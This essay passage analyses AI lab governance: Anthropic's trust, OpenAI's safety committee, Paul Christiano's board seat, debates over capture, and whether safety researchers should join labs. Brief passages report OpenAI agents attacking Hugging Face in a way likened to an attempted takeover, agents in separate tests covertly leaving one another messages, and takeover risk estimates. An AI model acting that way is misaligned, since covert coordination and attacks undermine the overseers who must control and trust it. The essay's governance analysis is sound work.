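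The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and the powers Anthropic has described do not include halting a model. To stop a release they thought was dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that they "may not be able to remove a majority". Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its directors also have more latitude than OpenAI's. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that they may balance investors' interests against the public benefit and the people the company affects, even in decisions about safety.

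Stockholders may also be able to change the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to change it. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, though the required majority would grow over time. The designers called this a "failsafe" to protect stockholders. A separate forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, cited the stockholders' ability to act alone as a reason to doubt that the trustees had any real power, and noted that the company and some stockholders could enforce the trust agreement.

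Those terms predate the stock market listing, which may have changed them. If the third route still exists and the founders' votes count towards it, outside investors could not abolish the trust without the founders. That would protect the trust against Amazon or Google, each of which holds more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, but not against the founders and the large investors acting together if both found it inconvenient.

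Anthropic has no agreement like OpenAI's with California, and no law requires an independent audit of whether a public benefit corporation pursues its mission. Stockholders can sue the directors if they hold, alone or together, 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, which a few worried former employees probably could. Winning would be harder, because few courts have ruled on such cases and directors are protected from liability for informed, disinterested decisions.

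### The dropped promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor and Transformer reported the change.

The trust's response is not public. The trustees may have objected in private, or they may have agreed. They could reasonably have agreed, since a lab that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the pledge was among the company's most important limits on itself, and outsiders cannot tell whether the trust, which exists to protect the mission, even discussed its removal. If trustees disagreed and failed to persuade the board, their one strong response would have been to start replacing directors. That is a very large step to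 take over a policy document, and they would have faced much the same all-or-nothing choice as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds rather like the old pledge, but it comes from a chief executive, and the trust has no evident means of holding him to it.

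### November 2023 under the new rules

If several directors of the OpenAI Foundation came to believe, as Toner and her colleagues did, that Altman was misleading them, they would need a majority of a board on which he sits to dismiss him. Employees could then threaten to leave, as they did during the crisis. Many of them now have more to lose, because the Foundation's stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, compared with $86 billion in the 2023 share sale. The memorandum does not bind employees or OpenAI's suppliers.

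If the SSC instead halted a dangerous model, a delay of a few weeks would probably hold. A year-long halt might not, because it could cost employees as much as a dismissal would. The other directors might lose patience with Kolter well before then. The memorandum guarantees that the SSC has a chair from outside the PBC's board, but not that he keeps his job after an unpopular decision. If this check fails, it will most likely be because a majority of the Foundation's board, nearly all of whom also run the PBC, sides with the company.

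An attempt to remove the chief executive would probably fail sooner at Anthropic than it did at OpenAI. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could fill three board seats with people who shared their view, but the founders could keep them from controlling the other four. The staff would not need to sign a letter, as OpenAI's did. In that sense Israel was right that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic.

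The result changes if the founders disagree. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the seven founders decide by majority vote how to use their 50.1 per cent, so four of them could join the trustees against the chief executive. Together they would be in a much stronger position than Toner was, because founders who had helped build the company could give the staff a credible successor and a reason to stay. Anthropic's trustees therefore need the founders' agreement, much as OpenAI's directors turned out to need Murati's.

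Anthropic's trust would still face financial pressure. Employees who were not founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, but most of the rest stay locked up for as long as 180 days. A dismissal during those months would threaten wealth they could not yet turn into cash, as Altman's did when the Thrive sale was pending. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is more than thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, and owes $69.8 billion of the total within a year, so it could afford a pause of some months. A pause of several years would bring the trust into conflict with suppliers that have signed contracts, and some of the largest chip and cloud companies are now stockholders too.

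### Lessons from independent agencies

One proposal is that internal safety bodies should borrow features from independent government agencies. Central bank governors, for example, typically serve long fixed terms, so a government cannot simply sack them over an interest rate it dislikes. They also have their own economists and publish reasons for their decisions.

Each of these features would fix a specific weakness at OpenAI. If Kolter had a fixed term, the other directors could not remove him for halting a profitable model. A few engineers who reported only to the SSC might have asked in May or June why agents in separate tests were leaving one another messages. Published decisions would show which two models the committee delayed, and whether it had anything to do with GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's trustees could also publish their view whenever the company weakens a safety commitment, without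 replacing any directors.

None of this would stop researchers from leaving. A researcher who dislikes the SSC's rules can escape them by changing jobs, whereas a banker who moves to another bank is still supervised by the same regulator.

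## Whether a board seat costs safety advocates their independence

Even a well-designed board is a poor check on a company if its members stop criticising the company. Some people in the AI safety community think this has happened to many of their colleagues who have ties to AI labs. They call it capture, which means that people meant to check an organisation come to serve its interests or stop criticising it. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

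### What counts as capture

Suppose a parent who has complained about a school for years joins its governing body. She is exercising ordinary discretion when she refuses to tell other parents what is in a teacher's disciplinary file. When she says in public that the school is good, she is endorsing it, and she may well be right. She is censoring herself if she later suspects that the head teacher is hiding bad exam results but says nothing because she wants to keep her place. The school has captured her if, a few years on, she regularly defends the head teacher against parents who make the complaints she used to make.

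Nobody needs to have bribed her, and she may not have noticed the change. Self-censorship does not always end in capture, since a governor can stay quiet about one problem to fix another. But the other parents will find it hard to judge her, because they mostly see silence, which could come from discretion, self-censorship or capture.

Critics of taking a board seat at an AI lab argue that such ties make safety advocates withhold criticism, and that their presence reassures regulators, journalists and recruits that somebody careful is watching. They also argue that the influence advocates gain is too small to make up for either harm. The claim about influence matters most, because few people would mind a director's silence if she had used her position to stop a dangerous model. It is also the hardest to check, since a director's successes usually happen in private.

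### Open Philanthropy's seat in hindsight

The oldest example is the board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. After Altman's dismissal, one forum writer complained that people worried about AI risk had given him money and credibility without good reason to trust him, and had then mostly refrained from criticising OpenAI. Another replied that they had never had much to bargain with, which would mean that directors worried about AI risk had only the power Altman chose to give them. This writer argued that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy in and could have covered the $30 million himself, and that hardly anyone noticed when the arrangement lapsed after three years.

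If Altman could easily have replaced the money, the grant probably did little to speed OpenAI up, which weakens the fear that the funders hastened a dangerous technology. But it also suggests that much of what OpenAI gained from the deal was the funders' reputation, which supports the complaint about credibility. The second forum writer explained Altman's behavior more charitably, saying he sincerely wanted a board that could restrain him and changed his mind once OpenAI became enormously valuable. Even if that is true, he could still have benefited from the funders' reputation.

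Holding the seat did not obviously make people less independent. One forum writer understood that Toner was meant to replace Karnofsky on the board. Toner published the paper that displeased Altman and later voted to dismiss him. If a director loyal to Altman had held her seat, the vote would have been tied three to three. The seat may therefore have given the funders' side a decisive vote, although the decision lasted only five days.

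Forum writers also suggested that the funders could instead have stayed outside OpenAI and pushed for regulation. Another suggestion was that they could have made it a public condition of their support that their people on the board were free to criticise OpenAI, and reminded everyone of this by criticising it regularly. The second idea is attractive because people would notice if a director who usually complained went quiet. Altman might have refused the condition, but the funders would have learned something useful from a refusal in 2017.

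One writer disagreed that there had been a blunder, arguing that people had managed a difficult situation as well as they could and warning against drawing large conclusions from a single event. This argument is fair when applied to the grant's overall value, because nobody knows who would have sat on the board without it. It is a weaker defence of the funders' public silence, which they could have ended at any time.

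### Christiano's reasons for joining

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later ran AI safety work at the US government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

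The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC, and would be a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* overstated his position by describing him as joining both boards. Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, has a similar arrangement.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of people permanently losing control of AI systems if it "rises to the occasion". He thought that these systems might soon automate AI research and that their abilities could then grow very quickly, which might lead to such a loss of control. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but warned that these were subjective beliefs and not the output of a precise model.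 He did not think that the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

A high estimate of the danger makes the decision whether to take the seat more important, but doesn't settle it. If Christiano's presence lowered the three-year risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting a catastrophe in which, he believes, most people could die. For someone who accepts these estimates, even that small chance is a strong reason to take the seat. But if his name also made legislators slightly more relaxed about OpenAI, and the risk rose by a tenth of a point as a result, the benefit would disappear.

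Christiano tried to limit the credibility he lent OpenAI by writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices in particular. The OpenAI Foundation, however, called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. OpenAI therefore benefits from his independence. This makes it hard for him to avoid lending credibility, because a director who sometimes disagrees in public is better evidence of a serious board than one who never does.

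Press coverage was mixed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) treated his statement as an alarm about AI and mentioned the appointment almost in passing. Axios quoted praise from Taylor and a much milder remark from Christiano. Someone who read only Axios would probably have formed a better opinion of OpenAI.

OpenAI also had to appoint somebody, because California's deadline for a second director from outside the PBC's board was weeks away. If Christiano had refused, the seat might have gone to someone with less expertise or less concern about losing control of AI. That is a good argument for accepting, though a less prominent director would also have done less for OpenAI's reputation.

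Christiano remains a senior adviser at CAISI, but he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government has therefore lost the help of a very experienced evaluator, even when it tests models from OpenAI's competitors. His recusal is a sensible response to a conflict of interest and no sign of capture, but it weakens an outside check on the labs.

### The argument among his peers

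A former OpenAI researcher reacted by resigning from Constellation, an AI safety network whose strategy, the researcher believed, owed more to Christiano than to anyone else. The researcher thought the most important lesson of the past decade was how and why the companies building AGI had captured AI safety, and what would have prevented it. In the researcher's view, safety advocates could not reliably do good until they were willing to say plainly what those companies were doing, and Christiano had in effect committed himself not to say it by joining OpenAI's board. The researcher added that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the researcher, to behave with little integrity.

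Such an admission deserves some weight, since people rarely volunteer that a former employer corrupted them. But it is one person's experience as an employee, and a director who has no shares and no salary from the company's managers may feel less pressure. The claim that Christiano had committed himself to silence is a prediction, and it is better judged by what he did over the following two months than by his decision to join.

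The choice to leave Constellation in particular implies that capture can spread. If one respected person becomes reluctant to criticise OpenAI, colleagues who take their strategy from him may become reluctant too, even though they have no board seat or other tie to the company.

Another forum writer accepted that a board seat takes away independence and favoured a division of labour, in which some careful thinkers give up speaking freely to argue with governments and companies from within, while the rest stay independent. The writer thought Christiano had already made that trade when he went to work for the government.

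The proposal only works if enough capable people stay outside. One participant in the debate looked for someone still outside who held views like Christiano's and regularly explained them in public, but could not find a close substitute. The outsiders also need to be truly independent, which the researcher who left Constellation doubted. A funder could help by paying for several critics with no ties to any lab, so that losing one to a board would matter less.

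Others thought the answer depended on the job. One writer considered any technical work for OpenAI unethical, because the company would use it to build more powerful models, but thought serving on the safety committee was defensible. This writer trusted Christiano to resign and publicly explain why if he changed his mind about OpenAI. Someone then raised a fact that made this trust harder to justify.

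### The agreement he signed when he left OpenAI

When Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, he presumably signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and he had never mentioned it publicly. The writer who had defended his appointment conceded that this was evidence that he would be unwilling to blow the whistle.

When forum writers asked him about it, Christiano acknowledged that he had not addressed the matter publicly, and he gave a timeline and an analysis of what had gone wrong. One writer pressed him on the terms, reading OpenAI's standard agreement as also barring former staff for life from interfering with the company's relations with employees, suppliers and investors. On this reading, anyone who disclosed the agreement risked losing the value of their shares. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it but rejected this analysis of its legal and practical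 effect. He said he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still held none. His defender found the explanation reasonable.

The answer about equity is reassuring for the present because Christiano, unlike most people inside the company, has no shares that would lose value if OpenAI did. It does less to excuse the years of silence. People who read his views on AI risk between 2021 and 2026 did not know he had promised not to disparage one of the main companies. If he seldom criticised OpenAI, they could easily have concluded that he had few complaints.

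He was more open about the restraint that came with the board seat. In September he told forum readers how he would handle public communication as a director, and some took him to mean that he would soften his tone. One mocked him for this because stories about misbehaving AI agents had just made the front pages. Another thought the disclosure useful because readers could now work out roughly what he would have written without the seat. That seems right, since a reader who knows that a director is softening his words can assume that his private opinion is at least as harsh as what he writes, though she still can't know which criticisms he has left out.

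### What he has said as a director

Christiano spoke more in public during his first two months on the board than he had for some years. In November 2026 he gave three talks in the Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the opening of the first lecture. Christiano told the audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also said an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of the audience.

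Rob Wiblin, who introduced the recording, had long been frustrated at how little Christiano published. The government job may have restrained him more than the board seat does. Wiblin also stressed that Christiano was speaking for himself and not for the Foundation. A director who speaks only for himself can be blunt without committing his colleagues to his views.

His estimate of the danger seems to have risen since he joined. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The rise from September's 4 per cent may be smaller than it looks, because 4 is closer to 10 than to 1 by ratio. But he also said his view of how fast AI could advance had recently changed a lot. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him attributing this to AI's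 performance in mathematics and computer science research, and to evidence from Anthropic and the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

Christiano was not noticeably more alarmed before he had a seat to lose, either. Fortune (2023) reported his view that the most likely way for people to die was after they had deployed AI everywhere and come to depend on it. Futurism quoted him as putting the chance of doom at perhaps "50/50" soon after AI reached human level. That figure is not directly comparable with the one in his lecture, because the conditions differ, but the seat has plainly not made him sound relaxed. Zvi thought that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

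General warnings are weak evidence of a director's independence, however, because a director risks little by repeating what OpenAI's own leaders now say. In his September statement, Christiano said that many researchers and leaders at OpenAI shared his concern about AI rapidly improving itself, and he singled out a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Christiano risks more when he asks the company to give something up. He told Patel that labs should pause further progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. OpenAI is one of those labs, and it would fall behind if it stopped alone. He also said that the labs' risk assessment and governance, which his committee oversees at OpenAI,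 were probably not mature enough to notice when things began to go wrong.

Christiano has also drawn on OpenAI's failures. In the lectures he argued that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, although the agents were not trying to take over completely. Kolter, by contrast, had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents as of September, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. His silence may be the ordinary discretion of a chair during an investigation, but Christiano's example suggests that a member of the SSC can say much more.

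The seat may even have helped him to be heard. Constantin's headline identifies him as an OpenAI board member, and so does the headline of a hostile article, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026). The same words from the head of a small research nonprofit would probably have attracted less attention.

Wilkins thought Christiano's position undermined his message. If Christiano truly believed such products could wipe out humanity, Wilkins asked, why was he not ripping the wires out of the walls? Wilkins overlooks the difference between building a dangerous product and overseeing the people who build it. Someone who thinks a factory is unsafe has good reason to become its safety inspector. But an inspector who stays for years while nothing improves eventually helps the factory more than the workers, so whether Christiano has a good answer to Wilkins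 depends on what OpenAI does.

### Signs of capture and signs of influence

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It can judge their directors in the same way, and he has made this easier by saying what he wants. If OpenAI continues its work on algorithms without fixing its security, and he goes on saying that this is wrong, he will have kept his independence, though he may have little influence. If he instead argues that OpenAI is an exception, without new evidence that outsiders can examine, that would look like capture. It would also be a bad sign if he vouched for safeguards that nobody else could test, or criticised Anthropic for conduct that he excused at OpenAI.

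Influence would show up in decisions that managers did not want to make. A delayed release is weak evidence of it if executives had already decided the model wasn't ready. The evidence would be much stronger if the SSC stopped a profitable project over executives' recorded objections and the project stayed stopped. Influence could also show up in OpenAI giving the committee its own technical staff, or publishing security evidence that Christiano had asked for and managers had resisted releasing.

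Outsiders should pay particular attention to the company's internal projects, because Christiano mainly fears AI systems that automate research before their release. If the SSC delayed several products but never slowed an internal project, it would have done little about the danger that persuaded him to join.

Confidentiality will hide much of this, but a director can prepare for that. Some internet companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret government orders, so that readers can draw their own conclusions if the statement disappears. Christiano could similarly state every few months that managers had not overruled the SSC on a serious safety question. If he stopped, people would have reason to suspect that they had, and he would not have to reveal any details. Resigning and giving his reasons would be clearer, but he could do that only once, and OpenAI could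 give his seat to someone less worried.

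## Arguments for and against safety staff working inside AI labs

Unlike Christiano, who can vote to halt a model, most people who join a lab to make it safer have only a manager, some colleagues and a share of the computers. They may still be able to do useful work if the lab funds it and uses the results, just as an engineer at a car company can design better brakes without the power to fire the chief executive.

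OpenAI's directors lost in November 2023 because they asked staff, investors and Microsoft to accept a decision that threatened their money and their leader. Safety researchers who find a cheap way to catch a misbehaving model threaten neither. The directors' defeat is therefore weak evidence against taking a safety job. But these researchers depend on their managers' goodwill, and after the crisis they could hardly count on a board to restore it if they lost it. How OpenAI treated its safety researchers over the following months is better evidence about such jobs than the directors' defeat.

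### Reasons to join or stay

The simplest argument for working inside a lab is access. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that insiders may get stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than they would elsewhere. Someone who writes a lab's safety procedures can also talk every day to the people who must follow them.

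Holden Karnofsky, who once held Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, joined Anthropic in early 2025. He explained his reasons that July in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He argued that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company that competes at the frontier. Such a company can invent safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. If its reputation for responsibility attracts good recruits, rivals have to improve their own reputations. It can also tell the world how the most powerful models behave. A few years earlier, he had not been sure that any company could do all this and still keep up with its competitors.

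Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and said he was not a neutral party. The marriage was part of his reasoning, because much of what a nonprofit offers is neutrality and nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked. His decision is therefore weak evidence about what a researcher without such ties should do, though his arguments may still be good.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, followed him in November 2025. He said in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. One serious objection he raised to his own job was that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He replied that a system could also cause a disaster by following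 bad instructions faithfully, as in the story of King Midas, and that a lot of behaviour falls between obedience and defiance. The job shows what access can mean, since an outsider can publish an essay on how Claude ought to behave but only Anthropic decides what Claude's instructions are.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, thought that ten safety staff could substantially reduce the danger even at a careless lab, if they were thoughtful about it. His *Ten people on the inside* (2025) imagines a company that occasionally talks about AI risk but does not take it seriously, and that employs ten people who do. They have little political capital, and the company keeps them because firing them would be more trouble than letting them work. Their measures must therefore use little computing power and not slow anyone else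 down, or their colleagues will undo them. Outside researchers could help by designing methods that a tiny team can run by itself.

Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten safety researchers with 3 per cent of the company's computing power, but his readers doubted they would get even that much. One critic started from 1 per cent, their rough share of a research staff of a thousand, and cut it to perhaps 0.3 per cent because managers would value their work less than other people's. The critic thought 0.3 per cent was enough for useful safety research, and worried more about the condition that the ten not disturb anyone else's work, because almost every useful measure would. The critic saw a partial exception in checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact, which would inconvenience some people but probably not many. The critic also expected little from ten safety researchers picked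 at random, and Shlegeris agreed that some of them would need unusual political skill. His argument is therefore a good reason for a determined and tactful engineer to join a careless lab, but a much weaker one for a theorist who hates office politics.

Another reason to work inside a lab is that its leaders may change their minds. A lab that ignores its safety researchers this year may badly want their advice after an accident, and it could not hire and train a good team in a week. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 look like such a moment. Karnofsky expects a bigger one once AI systems reach roughly human ability, when he thinks a few months of their labour could amount to millions of person-years of work. Some of that work could go into making later systems safe, but someone would have to know what to ask for. However, this argument can justify almost any amount of waiting. A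 researcher who has changed nothing in four years can always say, perhaps correctly, that the important moment has not come yet.

Finally, if worried people stay away, labs will fill up with people who aren't worried. Karnofsky imagined everyone who shares his fears leaving AI companies at once. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. Although he would like AI to slow down, he thought such a departure would do more harm than good. He conceded that it would have slowed progress more ten years earlier, but doubted that anyone would have used the extra time well. Critics can reply that worried people helped create the race that now makes their absence seem futile. Carlsmith accepts part of this, writing that Anthropic's researchers had helped speed up AI in the past, for example through Dario Amodei's work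 on early GPT models.

### OpenAI's promise to the superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, a problem it called superalignment. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Within a year both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

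OpenAI never kept its promise to give the team 20 per cent of its computing power, according to half a dozen people who knew the team's work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). The team got its computing power from the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and received far less than 20 per cent. When it asked for extra capacity between budgets, which any OpenAI researcher could do, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions.

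*Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of the 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that the team received only 1 to 2 per cent. Another summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, adds that this was often on the company's oldest hardware.

The two percentages may not be shares of the same total, so the team did not necessarily get a tenth of what OpenAI had promised. The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Divided equally over four years, it would come to 5 per cent of that amount each year, and a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more. One of Kahn's sources complained that nobody had told the team how to interpret the promise. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest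 in the fourth, in which case OpenAI was not yet behind when it disbanded the team.

OpenAI would have a weak defence if it said that it planned to provide most of the promised resources in the fourth year. Had that been the plan, it would not have needed to keep refusing the Superalignment team's small requests in the first year, and it disbanded the team long before the fourth. People considering a job at a lab can still learn from the vagueness of OpenAI's promise, because a promise of resources means little unless it specifies what they are a share of, when they will arrive and who can complain if they don't.

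Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the board crisis caused the team's problems. Five said that the problems grew worse after it. Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to win arguments for computing power, never returned to work. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If the five are right, the safety researchers lost their most powerful advocate because of Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman, and the failure of one part of the inside strategy damaged another. The other source's account reflects worse on OpenAI, because it means the company was already neglecting its promise while Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, was chief scientist and a director. Both accounts could be true if the team had problems from the start and the crisis made them worse.

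In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. But a lack of computing power limited its work on more ambitious ideas.

### The departures of 2024

Leike explained his resignation in public posts in May 2024, writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that for some months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. His account deserves weight because he had run the team and seen the events himself, and five of Kahn's sources supported it. At least six other safety researchers had left various OpenAI teams in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

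Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised rigorous testing of the models then in development much more than theories about how to control far more powerful ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that moving the superalignment researchers into the wider research division might help, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. A safety researcher who sits beside the people training a model may hear about a problem sooner. But she loses a team leader whose job is to ask for resources on her behalf, and outsiders can't easily tell if she gradually moves into ordinary product work.

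Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he had not given up on working inside labs. His resignation is strong evidence against OpenAI as a place to do safety research in 2024, but hardly an argument against doing it at AI labs in general.

The reasons for the other departures are less clear. Shlegeris had talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought the companies were too careless. Most told him that they had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and he didn't think they had left mainly in protest. He usually advises such people to stay when their company has very few safety staff. A reader replied that around six people had used their departures from OpenAI to criticise its attitude to risk. A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion said he had left partly because he found the company's leaders untrustworthy, not because of their safety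 policies. He thought many of the policies that safety advocates had demanded, including some of his own, were mostly for show, though he wished OpenAI had better security.

If he left because the leaders were untrustworthy, a new policy would not have kept him. Nor did everyone who left necessarily find inside work useless, since a researcher can do good work at a company, come to dislike it and move on. But the departures left fewer experienced people who could do the work Shlegeris describes, which made the next researcher's job lonelier and possibly more important.

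### The dispute over advertising OpenAI's jobs

In July 2024 the debate turned to whether anyone should steer people towards OpenAI at all. 80,000 Hours runs a job board for roles it considers useful for solving serious problems, including roles at AI labs. In the forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) asked it to stop listing OpenAI jobs, citing the broken computing promise, the agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company, Toner's account of Altman's dishonesty and the warnings of people who had left. The job board seemed to bring more of the community's talent to OpenAI than any other channel.

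Raemon thought that a person with a clear plan, a good understanding of OpenAI and the strength to keep her own judgement might do some good there. But these qualities are rare, and a job board cannot select for them, because it shows the same advertisement to an experienced researcher and to a graduate who takes the word "alignment" at face value. Raemon also wanted the community to put pressure on OpenAI instead of supplying it with free recruits, even for security jobs, but admitted that the case for excluding those jobs was weaker.

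Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritize preventing an existential catastrophe. But he said that listing a job did not endorse the employer. Since the news stories of the spring, the board had listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety jobs, a small fraction of the company's advertised jobs. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody could steal its models. He thought the safety jobs were worth filling even if the people in them had little political power and came second to those making the models more capable.

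Raemon then asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI labelled a job "alignment" when it had little to do with safety. One advertisement on the job board sought someone to write fast code, run machine learning experiments and find new ways to use language models in alignment research. Raemon thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the job was really to improve the company's models. Barnes relied on OpenAI's description of the team, which he did not expect to be a straightforward lie. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its stated goal to put less weight on safety.

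Barnes's two tests are better than none, but they would not have caught the failure that had just happened. The superalignment team's stated goal was clearly focused on safety, and it published a substantial paper five months after OpenAI announced the team, so it would have passed both tests while managers were refusing it computing resources. A better test would include asking former members whether the team got the resources and access it needed. Barnes's argument about security was stronger. Security staff who prevent the theft of a dangerous model do some good whatever the lab's motives are, even if the lab ignores their advice on everything else.

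Barnes conceded that the warning on the listings needed to be more concrete and that he had neglected it. He also agreed to think about whether a listing implied endorsement after all. The job board kept OpenAI's jobs, but Raemon got a fuller explanation of how it chose them and what might change the decision to list them.

80,000 Hours was already rewriting its general advice. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that the organisation decided to do so in May because recent events had made it more worried about such jobs. In the 2023 version, it said that "many roles" had high potential to reduce AI risk. In the August 2024 version, which is still the basis of its advice, it says "some roles" and gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours continues to favour jobs in safety research, information security, some kinds of governance work and the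 design of safety policies. It tells readers to avoid most others, including sales, marketing and making models more powerful, unless they trust the company's leaders and structure enough to be enthusiastic about its success. It advises those who join to keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit, and says that the hope of changing a company's culture should not be a big reason to take a job.

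80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving. Readers might reasonably discount its view of Anthropic a little because of this connection, but the 2024 revision made its advice less favourable to labs, and the connection would not have pushed it that way.

### One person's net effect

Some people defend taking any job at a lab by arguing that somebody else would take it anyway. This argument relies on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a candidate declined the job. 80,000 Hours considers the argument weak. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up would. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, so one more good applicant probably means more work gets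 done. 80,000 Hours also considers replaceability too hard to model to matter much in most decisions, though even a rough model can show which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

Suppose a lab offers a researcher a job on its safety team. If the lab gives the team the computers it needs and adopts its methods, her work will lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10 in a million. But it will also make the models more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up the race, raising the chance by 3 in a million. The second effect is realistic, since 80,000 Hours notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many people regard as a safety technique, has arguably sped up the whole field. If she declines, the lab will hire a runner-up whose safety work would lower the chance by 6 in a million but also raise it by 2 in a million by speeding up the race.

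On its own, her work is worth 10 minus 3, or 7. But the runner-up's work would have been worth 6 minus 2, or 4, so by accepting she adds only 3. The numbers in this table are invented, and each unit is a one-in-a-million change in the chance of catastrophe.

| | Her safety benefit | Runner-up's safety benefit | Risk she adds through speed | Risk runner-up adds through speed | Net effect of her accepting |
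|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety job, company fully supports the team | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 | +3 |
| Same job, company supports a tenth of the work | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | −0.6 |
| Safety job with an excellent runner-up | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Engineering job making models more capable | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 9 | −0.5 |

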